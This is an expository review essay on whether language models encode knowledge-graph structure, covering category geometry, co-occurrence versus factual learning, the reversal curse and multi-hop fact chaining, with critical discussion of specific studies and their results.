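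Two coordinates are enough to show the geometry. Let the output vectors be (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "owl" and (0, 0) for "oak", and let the category vectors be:

- animal = (1, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1)
- bird = (1, −1)

The "animal" vector has a dot product of 1 with "dog" and "owl" and 0 with "oak". The "mammal" vector has a dot product of 2 with "dog" and 0 with the other two. The difference between the two category vectors, (0, 1), represents what distinguishes mammals from animals in general, and it is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues prove that the difference between any category's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's, if vectors meeting their definition exist. The difference between the vectors of two sibling categories, here (0, 2), is also perpendicular to the parent's vector.

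They tested the idea on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In slides for a conference talk on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) report that similarities between category vectors in Gemma 2B (an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B) reflect the distances between the categories in WordNet. The theory covers only the output layer, so it doesn't explain how the model classifies an owl as a bird.

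### Right angles that mean nothing

Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whiten the output vectors, which means they shift and stretch the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Whitening leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the hidden states are adjusted to match, but it pushes vectors towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this effect and the large number of dimensions explain the whole result.

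The post imagines a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are exactly perpendicular. Let each have length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If the vector for bleggs is the average (a + b + c)/3, its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg, although both categories are nonsense. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors, but the result requires the average.)

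The post also repeated the original analysis on lists of unrelated objects and on a random, untrained set of output vectors, and the same pattern appeared in both. Words for joy lay at roughly right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The example with letters works only because a contributes to both averages. If we estimate the vector for bleggs from b and c alone, it has a dot product of 0 with a and 1/2 with itself, so the right angle disappears. Real animal words should pass this stricter test if they share an "animal" component, because the average of some animals would still predict that component in others.

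Park replied to the post with a test of this kind, which split the training data when estimating each category's vector. The model's real vectors still produced right angles, but shuffled ones no longer did, so the result isn't only a product of shared words and high dimensions. However, the reply doesn't address joy and sadness. If whitening can make opposites look unrelated, a right angle is weak evidence about how two concepts are related.

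### The tree that co-occurrence predicts

A more serious challenge accepts that the tree is real but explains it without any reference to what a model does with categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. "Tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism", for example. They use the same normalised association as Karkada and colleagues, and find that in Wikipedia its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of links d between two words:

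f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for words two links apart, and 0.01 for words four links apart. We can fill in a table for the seven organisms from these values and find its main patterns, as with the months and the American states:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | organism | plant | flower | tree | animal | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
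| 2 | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The largest pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree. The next one separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart call this a hierarchical splitting geometry. They prove that the main splits run from coarse to fine in any tree with regular branching, as long as association is positive and falls with distance.

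Symmetry explains why the splits appear. If we multiply the table by a pattern that is positive for plants and negative for animals, "organism" stays at zero because it is equally far from both sides and their contributions cancel. "Flower" is closer to the plants, so its total is positive, and "bird" gets the matching negative total. A split further down the tree involves fewer words and accounts for less of the table, so its eigenvalue is smaller. Patterns 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues, so an analysis of real data may produce a mixture of them.

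To test this, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns, leaving out ambiguous ones, and sampled WordNet trees of 15 words with two branches at every step. They compared the leading patterns that the theory predicts with those in the actual vectors. If the columns of U are the k leading patterns in the data and those of V are the k predicted ones, the overlap is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where the bars denote the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random patterns.

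Word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia and the output vectors of Gemma 2B both did much better than shuffled vectors. The result also held against a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. Only 21 root words had 15-word trees under them, but 144 had seven-word trees, and most of those also beat the stricter baseline.

The agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still better than chance. Nava and Wyart gave the models single words such as "Animal" and didn't search for the best layer, so the result may understate what the middle layers contain.

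### Why the right angles need not be exact

The eigenvectors of a symmetric table can always be chosen to be perpendicular. A direction that separates plants from animals is therefore perpendicular to one that separates birds from fish, whether or not perpendicular directions are useful to the model. But a category's vector combines several of these patterns, so the right angles it forms are only approximate. In the second row of the table above, "animal" is at −0.45 and "bird" is at −0.39, so going from "animal" to "bird" moves slightly towards the plants, which would not happen with Park and colleagues' ideal vectors.

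Nava and Wyart checked this by building vectors from the formula for f(d) alone, without a language model or noise from real text. They then estimated category vectors by Park and colleagues' method. The difference between a child and its parent was again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent. Pairing children with random parents moved the results away from a right angle, both in these vectors and in Gemma's.

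They conclude that the geometry need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies, and their evidence supports this for output vectors. Their closing claim that this organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it" goes beyond that evidence, because co-occurrence can be sufficient to produce a tree without being the only reason a transformer has one. The theory also assumes that related words occur together, and part of the reason they do is surely that people write sentences like "an owl is a bird".

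The two accounts are partly compatible. Park and colleagues work out what the vectors must look like if they control categories cleanly, while Nava and Wyart explain how training could produce vectors close to these. They differ over deviations from the clean structure, which would be noise on the first account but should follow the co-occurrence statistics on the second. Only the second predicts how large each split should be, or that the same tree should appear in word2vec.

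### Middle layers and longer names

Both studies use single-token words, which leaves out most entities in a knowledge graph. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) instead studies hidden states in the middle layers, where a name like "Babe Ruth" has a single vector at its last token. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, adapts the linear relational maps of Hernandez and colleagues.

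They estimate a separate map for each level of each tree, such as from cities to countries or from countries to regions. As before, they derive each map from the model's rates of change, averaged over eight examples. Running the city-to-country map backwards from a parent such as "Japan" gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of hidden states for cities. They then assign Osaka to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with Osaka's hidden state.

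Sakata and colleagues tested two Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only links that a model got right in a multiple-choice question. They estimated the maps from some branches and tested them on others. For locations, they estimated the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

They also edited hidden states. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and counted a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". This is easier than Hernandez and colleagues' test, in which the new answer had to be the most likely of all tokens. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

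| Domain | Example | Correct parent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Toyota → automotive company | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| People | Lionel Messi → soccer player | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisms | panther → Carnivora | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Locations | Cairo → Egypt | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | information retrieval → information systems | 0.52 | 0.35 |

These averages mix easy and hard choices, since each tree has only a handful of categories near the top and many more lower down. Still, the maps outperformed an ordinary linear classifier in every domain, on both measures. They worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, while the hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120.

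With a multiple-choice prompt, the largest model, Qwen3 14B, had some of the lowest rates of successful edits, at 0.12 for organisms and 0.28 for people. Sakata and colleagues suggest that it may not encode the relevant information linearly. But with a plain prompt of the form "X is a", the rates rose to 0.47 and 0.78, so much of the apparent weakness seems to come from the format of the question.

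### Moving a map to another domain

A knowledge graph can use the same "kind of" label for birds and for footballers. If a model had a single representation of that relation, a map learned in one domain should work in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps often identified the right parent categories in a new domain, but edits based on them succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The model evidently doesn't always name a category using the same information that is enough to sort entities into it.

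The dimensions the maps used also overlapped less between domains than within them. This resembles Christ and colleagues' finding that maps extract properties. A map for animals may pick out the features that distinguish mammals from birds, which don't help distinguish boxers from golfers.

Sakata and colleagues argue that the domains nevertheless share a common structure. They treated each domain's category vectors as points, joined the points over increasing distances, and compared how clusters merged and loops formed. The average difference was 1.88 between two category trees and 4.87 between a tree and nouns from sources such as film reviews. However, some of the similarity between trees may come from shared processing, because the category vectors had all passed through linear maps and been scaled to the same length, while the other nouns' vectors came straight from the model.

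### Whether the origin of the tree matters

A category tree that comes from co-occurrence can be just as usable as one that comes from definitions. If a model can find the right category for an owl and relies on it when answering, it doesn't matter whether the category came from definitions or from the words that appear near "owl". The successful edits in Llama show that category vectors in the middle layers can change answers, which is consistent with Nava and Wyart's theory.

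But distance in a tree is a poor substitute for a directed link. "Bird" is two links from both "fish" and "organism", so the fitted formula gives both pairs an association of 0.17, even though "fish" is a sibling of "bird" and "organism" is a category that contains it. Telling the two pairs apart requires knowing each word's level in the tree, and the first pattern in the table barely separates "organism" from "animal". Sakata and colleagues' test doesn't settle whether language models do better, because it supplies the level in advance and only tests for the right category at that level.

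Co-occurrence should also produce errors when an animal's surroundings suggest the wrong category. Dolphins are mammals, but people write about them alongside the sea, boats and fish. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed the dolphin in Cetacea, the group that includes whales, but then placed it under fish. This is only one example, which Sakata and colleagues chose to illustrate a type of error. But they had removed the links that the model got wrong, so Llama must have been able to choose "mammal" in the multiple-choice question even though the linear map gave "fish".

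## Whether models learn a fact or only that its terms occur together

A language model could have a knowledge graph if it learns how probable each continuation is, given all the text before it, but not if it stores only how often pairs of terms occur together. The criticism that language models learn only correlations between terms conflates these two possibilities. People who make this criticism suspect that many of the models' correct answers come from a record of which words appear near each other. We would expect the same kind of record to produce a map that wrongly places the dolphin among the fish.

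### Two meanings of "correlation"

"Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" contain the same words, so they add the same amounts to the counts of how often each pair of words occurs together. Anything we compute from those counts, including pointwise mutual information and word vectors, will also be the same, so it can't show who taught whom.

A model with only this table could still guess who taught whom. If "Ann" often appears near "professor" and "Ben" near "homework", Ann was probably the teacher. Word vectors separate capitals from countries in much the same way. But the model would make the same guess, and be wrong, if Ben had taught Ann to drive.

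Counts that record which name came first would distinguish the two sentences. They would still treat "Ben was taught by Ann" like "Ben taught Ann", since Ben comes first in both. Nor can they capture the type of a relation, as two invented sets of sentences show:

| First set | Second set |
|---|---|
| Ann taught Ben | Ann sued Ben |
| Ann sued Cal | Ann taught Cal |
| Dee sued Ben | Dee taught Ben |
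| Dee taught Cal | Dee sued Cal |

In both sets, Ann and Dee each occur once with each verb, once with Ben and once with Cal. Each verb also occurs once with Ben and once with Cal. The counts for every pair of words therefore match, even when word order is considered, although the sets share no sentences.

Next-token prediction uses the whole context. After "Ann taught", the probability of "Ben" is 1 in the first set and 0 in the second. The probability of a sentence is a product of such terms:

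p(Ann taught Ben) = p(Ann) × p(taught | Ann) × p(Ben | Ann taught)

This gives ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼ for the first set and ½ × ½ × 0 = 0 for the second. A model that has learned these probabilities can correctly identify who taught whom and who sued whom, at least when the prompt uses wording from its training data.

Models have more trouble with a fact when a question words it differently from the training text. Training on "Ann taught Ben" rewards a model for predicting "Ben" after "Ann taught", but it doesn't directly affect what the model predicts after "Ben's teacher was". Questions that reverse a fact, negate it or use it indirectly are therefore the best tests of what a model has stored.

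Negation also shows the difference between learning a fact and learning that its terms occur together. The sentence "Toronto is not the capital of Canada" raises the pair count for Toronto and Canada, so if a model learned only pair counts, every such correction would strengthen the mistake. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use a hypothetical example with the same cities to illustrate a model that answers with the most strongly associated word.

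### Facts taught by statement and by reference

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested what models learn from plain statements of new facts. They invented 20 countries with capitals and gave each capital a famous animal. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models, Gemma 7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3, by training them further on a small amount of text stating these facts.

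One version of the training text stated each fact in ten ways, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The other version referred to the answer indirectly, in three types of passage. One type gave each of four cities a colour and ended by saying that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The other two were multiple-choice questions that ended with the letter of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong cities at random and shuffled the colours and letters.

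They measured two ratios after training:

Comparison ratio = p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / p(another city | The capital city of Andoria is)

Negation ratio = p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is not)

If a model has learned only which words go together, the comparison ratio should be high and the negation ratio close to 1. Plain statements produced this pattern in all three models. The logarithm of the ratio was between 13.6 and 22.1 for comparison and at most 0.003 for negation, so adding "not" made almost no difference. Indirect text produced logarithms of 2.1 to 6.5 for comparison and 1.6 to 3.4 for negation. These models preferred the right city less strongly, but adding "not" made that city less likely.

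They also tested whether the models could use the facts in other ways. The indirect questions asked, for example, which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Reverse question | Indirect question | Two-hop query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Plain | 100 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
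| LLaMA 3 8B | Indirect | 100 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Plain | 100 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Indirect | 97.5 | 100 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Plain | 100 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Indirect | 95.0 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

After training on plain statements, the models answered every direct question correctly but did much worse on everything else. Guessing would score about 50% on the indirect questions, so Gemma's 55% is close to chance. The larger LLaMA model did no better than the smaller one, but Zhang and colleagues trained it with a method that adjusts far fewer weights, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of size alone.

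The multiple-choice scores are weak evidence. According to the paper's appendix, they are meaningless if the training text included the multiple-choice template. The reverse questions are more informative. Most of the plain statements about capitals put the city first, so the models had been trained to predict the country from the city, yet they often failed when the question was worded differently.

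Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn co-occurrence from plain statements and true factual associations from indirect text. The results support a difference in what the models learned, but this description of it seems too simple, because the indirect text removes co-occurrence only within a single passage. The right city appears in every passage about its country, while any given wrong city, drawn at random from the other 19 capitals, would appear in about three of every 19. Over the whole text, the country would still appear with the right city more often than with any wrong one.

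A better explanation may be that a model has to learn different things to predict the two texts. It can predict the last word of a plain statement by memorising the sentence. To predict "green" in the passage about colours, it has to know which of the four cities is the capital and then find that city's colour. Without knowing the capital, it would be right one time in four. Both models learn the probability of a continuation given its context, but only the indirect text trains a model to use the fact for something other than repeating it.

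The researchers also looked for where each kind of learning takes place by resetting the fine-tuned weights to their original values layer by layer, starting from either end of the model. After training on plain statements, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice accuracy depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. Because the experiment changed the weights directly, it gives stronger evidence than a probe would. It suggests that a model can learn to recite a fact separately from learning to use it.

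They then used this result to improve training on plain statements. After the smaller LLaMA model had learned the sentences, they reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it again on the same text. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. Training only the lowest third from the start didn't help, probably because those layers can also memorise sentences.

All these tests used only 40 invented facts. Indirect text also helped with real facts from Wikipedia, but less. The smaller LLaMA model correctly answered 74.6% of questions that needed several facts after fine-tuning on indirect text, compared with 61.3% after fine-tuning on plain statements. The study also looked only at fine-tuning, in models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may succeed because common facts appear in many forms. Several later studies have tested more closely what happens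 when a question reverses a fact.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and others named the reversal curse in 2023 and demonstrated it with invented facts. One was that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*. A model that has learned this sentence can name the work when asked about Barrington, but often can't name Barrington when asked who directed the work.

The reversal curse is unsurprising given the training objective. A sentence that puts the name before the title trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. But the curse is also evidence against the simplest correlation view. If a model stored only how often two terms occur together, the title should bring up the name as easily as the name brings up the title. The model has instead learned an association whose direction comes from the word order of the sentence rather than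 from the relation it describes.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and that a proper test needs the inverse relation. The reverse of "Ann taught Ben" is "Ben was taught by Ann", and a usable knowledge graph has to support that inference without also supporting "Ben taught Ann". A model that relied on counts of how often the two names occur together would accept both.

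### Separate vectors for concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers can learn to reverse facts but have trouble linking two representations of the same entity. The binding problem is cognitive scientists' term for the general difficulty of combining scattered information into one concept.

Researchers trained transformers from scratch on random facts with six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, the training text gave every fact in both directions. For a second group, it gave each fact in only one direction, and the test asked for the other. To succeed, a model had to learn from the first group which relations were inverses and apply this to the second.

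In the first version, each entity and relation had its own vector and no name. Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each right answer ranked first, ½ for each ranked second, and so on. With 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group, the scores were between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best test scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance, but they show that an ordinary transformer can learn the skill.

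In the second version, every entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. Accuracy on the reverse questions fell to 0.0%, no matter how many layers the model had.

Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The first is that the model can represent the same person inconsistently. When it reads "Ann", it forms a vector for her in the lower layers, and when it predicts "Ann" as an answer, it forms one in the upper layers. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that these vectors match, so what the model learns about Ann as a subject may not carry over to Ann as an answer.

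The second is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the vector of another with a similar name. Let a and b be the vectors for two entities, and let α and β be the activations that produce them in the last MLP layer of the part that recognises names. If L is the loss and η is the size of a training step, the change in a is:

Δa = −η [(α · α) ∂L/∂a + (α · β) ∂L/∂b]

The first term is the intended change to a, and the second is an unwanted change meant for b. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α · α is 2 and α · β is 1, so the unwanted change has half the weight of the intended one. The model's activations for two people with the same surname are likely to overlap, so learning a fact about one also alters the model's vector for the other.

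To address inconsistency, the researchers changed what the model predicts. They used a design based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one part of the model turns each name into a vector and another predicts the answer's vector instead of its name. Training favors predictions that are closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. These models learned to reverse facts, but they did worse with more layers or more shared names. When 20 entities shared each token, some deeper models scored close to zero.

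Wider layers helped a little. A memory layer, which can in effect give each name its own vector, helped much more. Two wide transformer layers with nearly the same number of parameters did worse, so the gain didn't come from size. A standard transformer with a memory layer still failed, so the memory layer helped only when the model predicted vectors instead of names.

This is good evidence for the binding account in small models, but the new design isn't a general solution. Wang and Sun had to know in advance where the model represents each concept, and they acknowledge that their memory layer would interfere if one entity had several names. In knowledge-graph terms, they supplied the nodes and the model learned the links, whereas a language model also has to learn that "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same node.

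### Changing the training text or the objective

A model can also learn the reverse of a fact by filling in blanks. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token prediction with two alternatives. In the first, the model fills in a blank using the text on both sides. In the second, it reads a sentence with blanks, then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. The tests used held-out facts that had appeared in only one direction.

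Next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout, including on a set of 20,000 symbolic facts, 99% of which the training text gave in both directions. Filling in blanks scored 100% on that set, 60.2% on comparisons between nonsense words and 86.4% on facts about fictional celebrities. The second alternative scored 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0% on the same three sets. These two methods used different pretrained models for the last two sets, so we can't attribute the whole gap between their scores to the method.

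When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the entity that the reverse question asked for, the improvement disappeared and accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. The models had improved because they practised predicting the first entity from the second, not because they worked out the reverse fact from the forward one.

The researchers also compared the hidden activity in a model's MLP layers just before it answered a forward question and just before it answered the reverse. The two remained far apart. A linear probe couldn't reliably tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and another one, even an unrelated one. They take this as evidence that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

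That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The model is about to produce a different name in each case, so the vectors could be far apart even if both answers came from the same stored knowledge. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a non-linear connection between the two directions, as the researchers acknowledge.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a model can learn some reverse facts without seeing them. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. A pretrained model with one billion parameters then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none when it was trained on forward facts alone.

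They explain this with a one-layer transformer, in which gradient descent tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A simplified case with two people shows the idea. Let the columns stand for Alice and Bob as inputs and the rows for Alice and Bob as answers. Training has taught the model to get from Alice to Bob, and x is the weight of the reverse link:

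| Training text | Row for Alice | Row for Bob | Nuclear norm at x = 0 | Nuclear norm at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | (0, x) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Forward fact and identity sentences | (1, x) | (1, 1) | 2.24 | 2 |

When the training data contains only the forward fact, the smallest-norm solution has no reverse link. Adding the identity sentences, which link each person to themselves, produces a smallest-norm solution that includes the reverse link, even though no sentence stated it.

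The proof assumes part of the answer by setting the vector for "wife" to the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the model doesn't have to learn that the relations are inverses. Still, the experiment with the pretrained model weakens the claim that reversal always needs practice in the reverse direction, because "The name of Alice is Alice" gives the model practice at predicting "Alice" but not at predicting it from "Bob".

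### Reverse questions on recent models

These experiments all teach models invented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact, a direct question asked for the entity that came second in the source text, and a reverse question asked for the one that came first. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply the second entity when given the original passage up to where that entity appeared.

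Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5's gap is much smaller than the gap in the experiments with invented facts. But the web often states a well-known fact in both orders, so a model may have learned the reverse directly. The 74% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 can work out a reverse fact it has never read.

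The gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models know the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can use the forward fact to check whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. Merely associating the two names might also be enough to pick the right answer.

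Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of facts that weren't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. The model might produce candidate answers while thinking and then check them in the forward direction, which would make an open question more like a multiple-choice one.

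How well known a fact was affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. Models' much lower accuracy on rare facts therefore doesn't show that they haven't stored those facts.

These models handled rephrasing well, unlike the models Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions, and none showed a significant difference. This suggests that the brittleness of facts learned from a few plain statements is a poor guide to facts a model has seen many times. They didn't test negation, so the same may not be true there.

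In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues easily changed which fact open models retrieved by altering the context without altering its factual meaning. They suggest that some words in a prompt act as cues for an associative memory.

### Causal claims in text

A language model can learn about causes from text that states them outright. It can learn from "Smoking causes lung cancer" the same way it learns a country's capital, and the link has a type and a direction. The common objection that a system trained on correlations can't know about causes is true of a system that only counts how often pairs of words occur together. A correct answer learned from such a statement depends on somebody having worked out the cause and written it down. It doesn't show that the model could have inferred the cause from data about smokers.

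Correlations alone don't show what causes what. Suppose 50% of a population has trait A, 50% has trait B, and 40% has both. Then 80% of the people with A have B, and 80% of the people with B have A. These figures would be the same if A caused B, if B caused A, or if a third factor caused both. We need an experiment or further assumptions to choose between these explanations.

Elazar and colleagues needed such assumptions to estimate how pair counts affect a model's answers without retraining it. They drew a diagram with arrows showing which factors could affect which others. Wherever they left out an arrow, they assumed that one factor had no direct effect on another, which the data alone couldn't establish.

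A test of causal inference has to use unfamiliar variables, because a model could answer questions about smoking from memory. The test would list correlations between variables with arbitrary names, and the model would have to identify which causal conclusions follow. A model that failed could still have a usable graph, since knowledge graphs also contain causal links that people copied from text, and a graph isn't expected to infer those links itself.

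### The reply that these are still statistics

Probabilities over whole contexts are still statistics, so a defender of the correlation view can accept all of this. But in this broad sense the view is compatible with a knowledge graph, because we can write a stored triple as a conditional probability, such as p(France | Paris, capital of) = 1. Saying that a model has "only statistics" is informative only if we also say which statistics it has and how it extends them to wording it hasn't seen.

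The evidence partly supports a narrower version of the reply, that a model's probabilities follow the wording of its training text more closely than the facts behind it. This version fits well with the reversal curse and the failures with negation after plain statements. It explains less well why rephrasing made so little difference to facts from pretraining, or how sentences about people's names could help a model reverse a statement about a marriage.

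Relying on association isn't always a fault. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that has never read where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born. It could reasonably guess Rome because his name is Italian, and it would be correct. But the answer alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or had stored the fact.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) notes that explanations of it are based almost entirely on models that predict text from left to right, so it could be a general limit on learning relations or a side effect of that kind of training. Wang and Sun attribute it to the way models represent entities, while Calderon and colleagues attribute it to problems with recall.

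Recent models may do well on reverse questions because they store one fact that they can use from either end, or because they have read many facts in both orders and store each order separately. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. If researchers change a fact in one direction, the answer to the reverse question should also change if the model stores a single fact, but not if it stores each order separately.

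## Whether stored facts can be chained and changed consistently

A query to a knowledge graph can chain (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, has capital, Austin) to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. Editing one link also changes every answer that depends on it. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and someone updated the second triple, the same query would return Houston, because each query uses the current triples.

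A language model with a usable graph should be able to chain stored facts and change them consistently. Models often can't, even when they answer questions about the individual facts correctly. This would count against a stored graph if the links were missing, but a model may have the links and be unable to follow them before it has to answer.

### Two facts and the entity between them

The question about Dallas is a two-hop query. The first hop, f, leads from Dallas to Texas, and the second, g, leads from Texas to Austin, so the answer is g(f(Dallas)). The question doesn't name Texas, which is called the bridge entity because it links the two hops.

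With chain of thought, a model can first write "Dallas is in Texas" and then answer a single-hop question about Texas. To answer in a single pass, it has to get from Dallas to Austin before it writes anything. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so the model must retrieve the bridge entity, Texas, before the layer that looks up the second fact. If layer 8 is the first to represent Texas, but only layer 5 can look up the capital of Texas, the model can't combine the two facts in that pass, even though it stores both. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that chaining random facts in a single pass takes extra layers or much larger embeddings, and this ordering constraint is one reason why.

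As with Paris and Europe, a model might get the right answer from a direct association between Dallas and Austin, without using Texas.

### Signs that models retrieve the bridge entity

In 2024, Yang and others found substantial evidence that models retrieve the bridge entity, but weaker evidence that they then use it for the second hop. The same year, Biran and others inserted hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to look up the second fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, describe this as improving performance on multi-hop questions. We would expect this improvement if the bridge entity often appeared too late.

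In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question. They broke the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for Texas became active and contributed to features that promote "Austin" as the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of chaining than a correct answer alone, because the researchers changed only the middle of the chain and the answer changed to match. But they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a chain and a shortcut.

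### Answers with and without an intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 tasks to test how often models chain facts. In one task, models had to give the birth year of a film's director, and in another, the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new input.

They measured the compositionality gap, a term from earlier work by Press and others. It is the share of cases in which a model gets the combined question wrong, out of those in which it gets both single hops right. For Llama 3 3B, a small Meta model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, they compared more models:

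| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap was no smaller for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. Reasoning before answering helped o4-mini the most, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model for anyone to be sure why. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

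Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined Llama 3 3B on questions it answered correctly, using the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one and checks which tokens would score highest. In the antonym task, the antonym became readable before its translation. A typical sequence was "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". For films, the director's name never became readable, although the model gave the right birth year.

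In 82% of examples, the case was clearly of one type or the other, with the intermediate answer either ranking among the top two tokens at some layer or never reaching the top ten. Whether it appeared was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on the task. The geometry of the embeddings was a better predictor. The model was less likely to show an intermediate answer when adding roughly the same offset to each input's embedding gave the answer's output vector, as in a word2vec analogy. How well a task fit this pattern explained about 65% of the variation across tasks in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared.

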